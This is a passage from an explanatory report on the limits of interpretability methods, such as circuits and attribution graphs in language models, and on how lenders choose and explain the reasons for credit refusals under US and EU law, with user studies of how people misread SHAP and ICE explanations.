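The researchers also changed the pattern that a single piece writes, so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional method trained on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge picking a favourable case. Still, a successful edit is useful evidence because it tests a prediction about what the piece does.

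The approximation is far from exact. With only the needed pieces in place, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to about 3, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. Simple descriptions were also fragile. The researchers reduced the bracket prediction to 14 pieces, but this version failed completely when they removed the other pieces in the most damaging way. For a similar prediction, they selected a version that could withstand such removals, and it had 162 pieces.

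### Arrows without functions

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs with these pieces as nodes. They acknowledge that an attribution graph shows how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that relates them. Nobody could use the graph alone to calculate the model's output.

This is the problem from the start of the report again, now between parts of the model. Suppose two internal values, A and B, are both 0.5 and feed into a third, C. A common way to size an arrow is to multiply a value by the slope of C with respect to it. The arrows from A and B are then 20 and 20 in all three of these cases:

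- C = 40A + 40B
- C = 80AB
- C = 80(A + B − AB)

If A rose to 1, C would become 60 in the first case, 40 in the second and 80 in the third, but the arrows don't show which case applies. If A and B were both 1, the arrows in the third case would be zero, even though C depends entirely on A and B. Bushnaq and colleagues warn about a similar effect in real models, where gradients underestimate influence that passes through saturated attention.

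Anyone with a model's parameters can calculate the functions between its neurons exactly. But we lack a description of how the pieces combine that is short enough to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues plan to study this next. Their preliminary results suggest that the pieces may combine in simpler ways than the worst case, but they consider the evidence far from definitive.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

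Researchers often summarise what they find inside a model as a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the network. There may be many circuits for the same task, although people talk about "the" circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that performed the task perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, meaning ways to describe their neurons as logical operations that fit the neurons' activations. Among similar networks trained on a single operation, larger ones had more explanations, and none had just one interpretation. Networks trained on several operations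 at once had fewer explanations.

The problem also affects language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They found one circuit, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and shared only 96, yet both named the recipient correctly every time.

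It's less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When the researchers kept only the connections outside the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections shared by both circuits were crucial, or the many connections outside both circuits interfered. Chen and colleagues argue against the idea that particular connections are crucial, because they found a circuit with only three connections and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. But they ran each circuit with everything else switched off, which shows what a circuit can do alone and is weaker evidence about what the whole model does.

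Different circuits can reflect the same computation. Makou and colleagues gave five language models a copying task, in which a sequence of words starts to repeat and the model has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Even repeating the search with equally common words produced different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, the search has to drop some of them, and small differences in the examples can determine which.

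Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two different rules, to check that their tests could detect real differences, and the tests did distinguish these networks. Comparing the connections in two circuits is therefore not enough to find out whether they compute different things. An investigator has to exchange parts between the circuits or run each on the other's examples.

Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake several computations for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods take a set of examples and return a single circuit without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. If a credit model used one computation for people with long credit histories and another for people with short ones, these methods would still return a single circuit for everyone.

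Redundancy inside a model can resemble the either-suffices rule. Goodfire changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz later asked how many neurons such a change requires, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in three smaller models. Each question took two steps, and Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from a question about only the first step, such as who the film's main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step, while changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

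For the *Lion King* question, changing the answer took between four and eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz set the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Naming only one of these subsets could describe its effect accurately but would wrongly suggest that the answer depended on those neurons alone.

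### Looking inside a credit model

None of these studies examined a lending model, so their success rates may not apply to one. Anyone with the file for a boosted-tree model can follow every step of its calculation for one applicant, but with hundreds of trees the full account is too long to be useful. A neural network for credit scoring would need the methods described here. It would probably be much smaller than a language model, and its inputs would have names and units, so exhaustive tests like those of Yavuz might cover more of it.

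Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts what the model does or helps people control it. This is a reasonable standard for a lender as long as the explanations predict the same scores for the applicants who matter. If one explanation is that the model multiplies income by payment history, and another is that it takes the smaller of the two, the lender can test them by running the model on an application for which they predict different scores, such as one where both inputs are 0.5.

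## What refused applicants are told and what readers infer

Refused applicants can't run the model or look inside it. They learn most of what they know about the decision from the lender's letter, called an adverse action notice in the United States. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law from 1974, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. Since Congress amended the law in 1976, a lender that refuses credit must also give its principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

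### Reasons without a how or why

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must disclose a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant, as the age of a car might. The CFPB doesn't require a set number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

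However, lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Congress seems to have wanted consumers to be told more. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, from Consumer Compliance Outlook, opens with a passage of legislative history that gives "short residence in the area" as an example of what consumers should learn. Most people can guess that a lender prefers a longer residence, but it is harder to guess whether "number of credit accounts" means too many or too few.

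Even when a list of reasons includes the direction of each one, it can fit very different decision rules. Suppose an applicant scores 0.4 on both income and payment history. All three lending rules refuse this applicant, who falls short of the 60 points needed for approval.

| Rule | Score now | Income raised to 1 | Both raised to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 32 | 56 | 64 |
| Both-needed | 12.8 | 32 | 51.2 |
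| Either-suffices | 51.2 | 80 | 76.8 |

Each lender could accurately list income and payment history in its notice. But a large enough rise in income alone would get the applicant a loan only under the either-suffices rule. Moderate improvements in both inputs would be enough under the either-suffices and additive rules, but not under the both-needed rule.

### Two acceptable ways to pick the reasons

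The CFPB accepts various methods for selecting reasons from a credit scoring system and describes two of them. Both compare the points an applicant earned for each factor with an average. The first uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

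The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose a lender uses the additive rule, and an applicant has an income of 0.5 and a payment history of 0.4.

| | Income points | Payment history points |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 16 |
| Average at the passing mark | 36 | 24 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 28 |

Compared with people at the passing mark, the applicant is 16 points short on income and 8 points short on payment history, so the main reason is income. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 12 points short on payment history and not short on income, so the main reason is payment history. A lender that named only one reason could name either input, depending on which comparison it used, and still meet the CFPB's standard.

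Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. This is true of the additive rule and of traditional scorecards, but under the both-needed rule, the points for income depend on payment history. Lenders with such models can use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two. It's unclear how anyone would check this when neither of the first two methods applies to the model.

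### Two circulars and a new rule

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which explain how it reads the law. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A footnote warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

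That warning applies to LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one. It applies less well to exact Shapley values, because a lender can calculate them without error and still not know whether the largest contributions are the principal reasons for a refusal.

The second circular, from September 2023, concerned the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders could not just tick the closest reason. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

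Shanklin and colleagues note that the CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with other guidance. They add that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, which require accurate reasons.

In April 2026 the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders must still send notices, and they still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

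Notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this mainly targets direct discrimination. If a model relies on a proxy, a notice can name the proxy accurately without revealing what it stands for.

### The European question

EU law requires the lender to explain more about how it used the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

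The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which of her personal data the company had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The company might meet the requirement by telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

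In the terms used here, the court requires some information about the decision rule but not the full internal computation. For the applicant with 0.4 on both inputs, the lender could report what would have happened with a higher income. An approval would rule out the additive and both-needed rules. Also reporting the result for 0.8 on both inputs would distinguish the additive rule from the both-needed rule. But this works only because there are three candidate rules. With a real model, a few variations show only how it treats a few nearby applications, and the lender chooses which ones to report.

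The revised Consumer Credit Directive, one of two other EU laws that cover similar ground, will apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, consumers will be able to ask a person at the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They will also be able to give their own view and ask for a review.

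Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. "Main elements" could mean little more than the principal reasons in a US notice, so the directive and the court's ruling seem more likely than Article 86 to give applicants information about the rule.

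### How a bank could choose the reasons

A lender whose model doesn't award points factor by factor needs another way to find the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed one based on Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that predicts the probability p that an applicant will default. They explain its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which rise with the risk, so a positive contribution counts against the applicant. The procedure has four steps:

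1. Choose a reference, which is an application the model would approve.
2. Put columns that measure nearly the same thing into one group, and switch the whole group at once.
3. Calculate each group's Shapley value for the difference between the applicant and the reference.
4. Name the groups with the largest contributions.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten columns designed to resemble credit bureau data. They trained a neural network and set the approval limit at a default risk of 25%. They measured each input's contribution against a favourable reference profile with a risk of 1.6%. These are the results for two refused applicants.

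| Group | First applicant (29.4% risk) | Second applicant (85.8% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Late payments and amounts past due | 0 | 4.476 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |

A credit inquiry is a lender's request for someone's credit record, usually made because that person has applied for credit. The first applicant's notice would name the length of their credit history and the number of inquiries. The second applicant's would name late payments and the length of their credit history.

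For the second applicant, the two largest contributions from single columns were 1.850 for the number of accounts recently past due and 1.712 for the amount past due. Without the grouping, a notice with two reasons would have listed two versions of the same problem and left out credit history, which came third with 1.565.

The lender has to form the groups before the calculation. The separate contributions of the three late-payment columns add up to 4.546, but their contribution as a group is 4.476. For the two balance columns, the sum is −0.173 and the group contribution is −0.328. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its columns' values, so lenders can't rely on adding up ordinary SHAP output to get it.

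Grouping also makes the reasons less specific. For example, a large contribution from Sudjianto and Burakov's block of credit limit, balance and utilisation doesn't show which of the three was the problem. The applicant would need to respond differently to each, and the law requires specific reasons, so the lender still has to examine the inputs within the group.

### A reference far from the threshold

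The contributions depend on the reference, which here is far from the approval limit. The limit of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The first applicant is at −0.88 and the reference is at −4.12. The applicant missed approval by about 0.22, but the contributions divide up the whole difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. About 93% of that difference is between an applicant who only just qualifies and an excellent one.

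Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the limit, in the direction of the refused applicant. A notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The first of the CFPB's two methods compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing mark. A nearby reference also helps applicants see where they fell short.

Nair and colleagues list several reference points that the procedure allows, including typical values for each column and the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. They report that lenders commonly use values at or close to the maximum, and suggest that medians would be more reasonable. They also see two problems with the nearest point. The position of the approval limit depends on a model estimated from data, and a reference point that changes from one applicant to the next may be hard to explain to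 customers. These practical difficulties seem less serious than telling someone who narrowly missed approval why they are not an ideal customer.

Nair and colleagues also want to restrict the model itself. They trained their network so that, for example, the predicted risk could never fall when late payments increased. On new data, this network ranked customers slightly better than an unconstrained one. The constraint is sensible because it prevents an improvement in a constrained input from counting against the applicant.

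The researchers' objection to decision trees is weaker, because any model with an approval limit separates nearly identical applicants. They object that a tree's predictions jump at its thresholds, so two nearly identical applicants can get clearly different risks, which they think lenders can't justify to applicants. But if a lender uses a smooth model with a 25% limit, an applicant at 24.9% still gets the loan and one at 25.1% doesn't.

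### The reasons that would help most

Shanklin and colleagues use an example to show how the procedure can leave out the most useful reasons. An applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, a missed payment and several recent inquiries. The short history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. The missed payment adds 3 by itself, and the inquiries add 2.5.

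The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect equally between credit history and utilisation, giving each 2. A notice with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone would remove the whole joint effect and lower the log-odds by 4, which would help more than correcting the delinquency or the inquiries.

If the applicant is 3.5 above the approval limit, correcting either of the factors missing from the notice would be enough for approval, but correcting only one of the named factors would not. This matters most when the record is wrong. If the lender had received a false figure for utilisation, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

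Shanklin and colleagues also have a counterexample to the obvious fix, which is to rank factors by how much the log-odds would fall if the lender corrected each one alone. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. The comparison below uses the same applicant and a penalty of 4.

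| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Effect of correcting it alone, if the penalty needs both | Effect of correcting it alone, if either triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for both rules, although the applicant needs to fix one factor under the first rule and two under the second. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone gives good advice under the first rule, but under the second it leaves out a penalty larger than the effect of the delinquency.

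Shanklin and colleagues argue that the Shapley ranking is right if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the difference in scores. The regulation doesn't define the phrase this way. Notices are also supposed to help applicants improve their records and correct errors, which favours naming the factors that would make the most difference if corrected. A lender that wants to use the ranking therefore has to explain why it serves these purposes. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement for it.

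In this example, a notice with four reasons would list every factor, but real models have more than four. A lender could also name the two factors together and say whether fixing one would be enough. The CFPB's interpretation doesn't require this extra detail, but it doesn't prohibit it.

### What people read into explanations

Even an accurate explanation can leave its reader with false beliefs about the model. Researchers first documented this among professionals. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools for explaining models, including SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Dennis Collaris and colleagues later found that data scientists' expectations of feature importance did not consistently match the assumptions of the methods used to calculate it.

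In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied people more like the recipients of a refusal letter. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. For the study, they trained a small neural network on six inputs from FICO's home-equity data and presented it as a model that decides on requests for a higher credit card limit.

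The interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score of 31, one at a time. The first was a SHAP chart. The second was a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest set of changes that would lead to a better result. The third was a set of ICE curves, which show how the score changes as one input varies. For each one, the interviewees answered four questions using only that explanation. No single explanation contained the answers to all four. The table shows how many interviewees inferred an answer that the explanation did not support.

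| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs had the biggest impact? | Supported | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did the current value help or hurt? | Supported | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Supported |
| What change would raise the score to 50? | 3 of 9 | Supported | Supported |

People generally read an answer correctly if the explanation contained it. When the answer was missing, they rarely noticed and reasoned from an assumption about how the explanation worked. One interviewee thought that inputs with negative contributions must be too low and should increase, but the sign of a contribution doesn't show which way to change an input. Others thought the steepest ICE curve marked the most important input. All nine expected the trends in one applicant's curves to apply to other applicants, which is wrong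 for rules in which inputs interact.

All nine interviewees assumed that they could add up the effects from several ICE curves, and the researchers counted this as a valid use of the curves. Adding the effects works only if the inputs don't interact. Under the either-suffices rule, an applicant with 0.4 on both inputs has 51.2 points, and raising either input to 1 adds 28.8. Adding both gains predicts a score of 108.8, but the true score with both inputs at 1 is 80.

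Xuan and colleagues call explanations like these "leaky" because reading them correctly depends on details the explanations are meant to hide. The same chart can be adequate for one question and misleading for another.

The researchers next showed interviewees all three explanations side by side, which together could answer every question. Many stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive. They took any explanation that seemed to agree with it as confirmation, and some ignored any that didn't. The researchers then gave them a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Several people still kept their earlier misreadings because the chatbot never told them why the first explanation couldn't answer the question.

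### What corrected the misreadings

Xuan and colleagues built a new chatbot to supply this missing step and tested it online. They kept data from 316 participants, divided among six groups of 51 to 54 people. Half of the groups saw SHAP charts and the other half saw ICE curves. Within each half, the groups received different kinds of help:

- The first group saw the explanation with a short note on what it showed.
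- The second could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question and why.
- The third had a chatbot that did the same and then supplied another explanation that could answer the question.

Participants practised on two applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Only four of the ten could be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants gave that response when it was correct.

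| Help during practice | SHAP chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People with only a note and a SHAP chart gave a definite answer to about 71% of the questions that the chart could not answer, and people with only a note and ICE curves did so for about 84%. The full chatbot raised the share of correct responses by 37 percentage points for SHAP charts and 44 for ICE curves. All the differences between the three kinds of help were statistically significant.

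Participants did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, which is good evidence that they learned to tell these questions from the ones it could not. With SHAP charts, accuracy on the four questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with the first chatbot and 80.4% with the second. With ICE curves, the full chatbot raised it by 13.4 points. If participants had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, because the chatbots repeatedly told them that an explanation could not answer their question, their accuracy on these four questions should have fallen.

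Part of the improvement could come from extra practice, because the groups with chatbots spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until an applicant next received a letter. The online study also had no group whose chatbot supplied other explanations without pointing out limits, so the evidence that supplying them is not enough comes only from the nine interviews.

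Participants did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand with a chatbot than without one. The researchers can't rely on these ratings to detect misreadings, because people who had only a note gave similar ratings but got most of the unanswerable questions wrong. Among participants with SHAP charts, those whose chatbot only explained limits rated the charts as less detailed than those without a chatbot did. That could discourage a lender from disclosing what an explanation leaves out, although the ratings recovered when the chatbot also gave another explanation.

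About 77% of the questions people asked the chatbots could not be answered from the explanation on the screen, although a language model sorted the questions and may have made mistakes. When the explanation was a SHAP chart, the most common of these questions was what the applicant should change. Recipients of an adverse action notice probably want to know the same thing, and a notice gives them less information than a SHAP chart because it can leave out both the size and the direction of each effect.

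Nobody in this study read an actual notice, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to real notices. But the two parts of the correction would fit into a letter. Under the both-needed rule, the lender could tell the applicant with 0.4 on both inputs that income and payment history were the principal reasons for the refusal, and that this doesn't mean improving one of them would be enough. It could add that it reran the application with the highest possible income and would still have refused it. The lender would also have to make clear that this result applies to its current model, which it might replace before the applicant reapplies.
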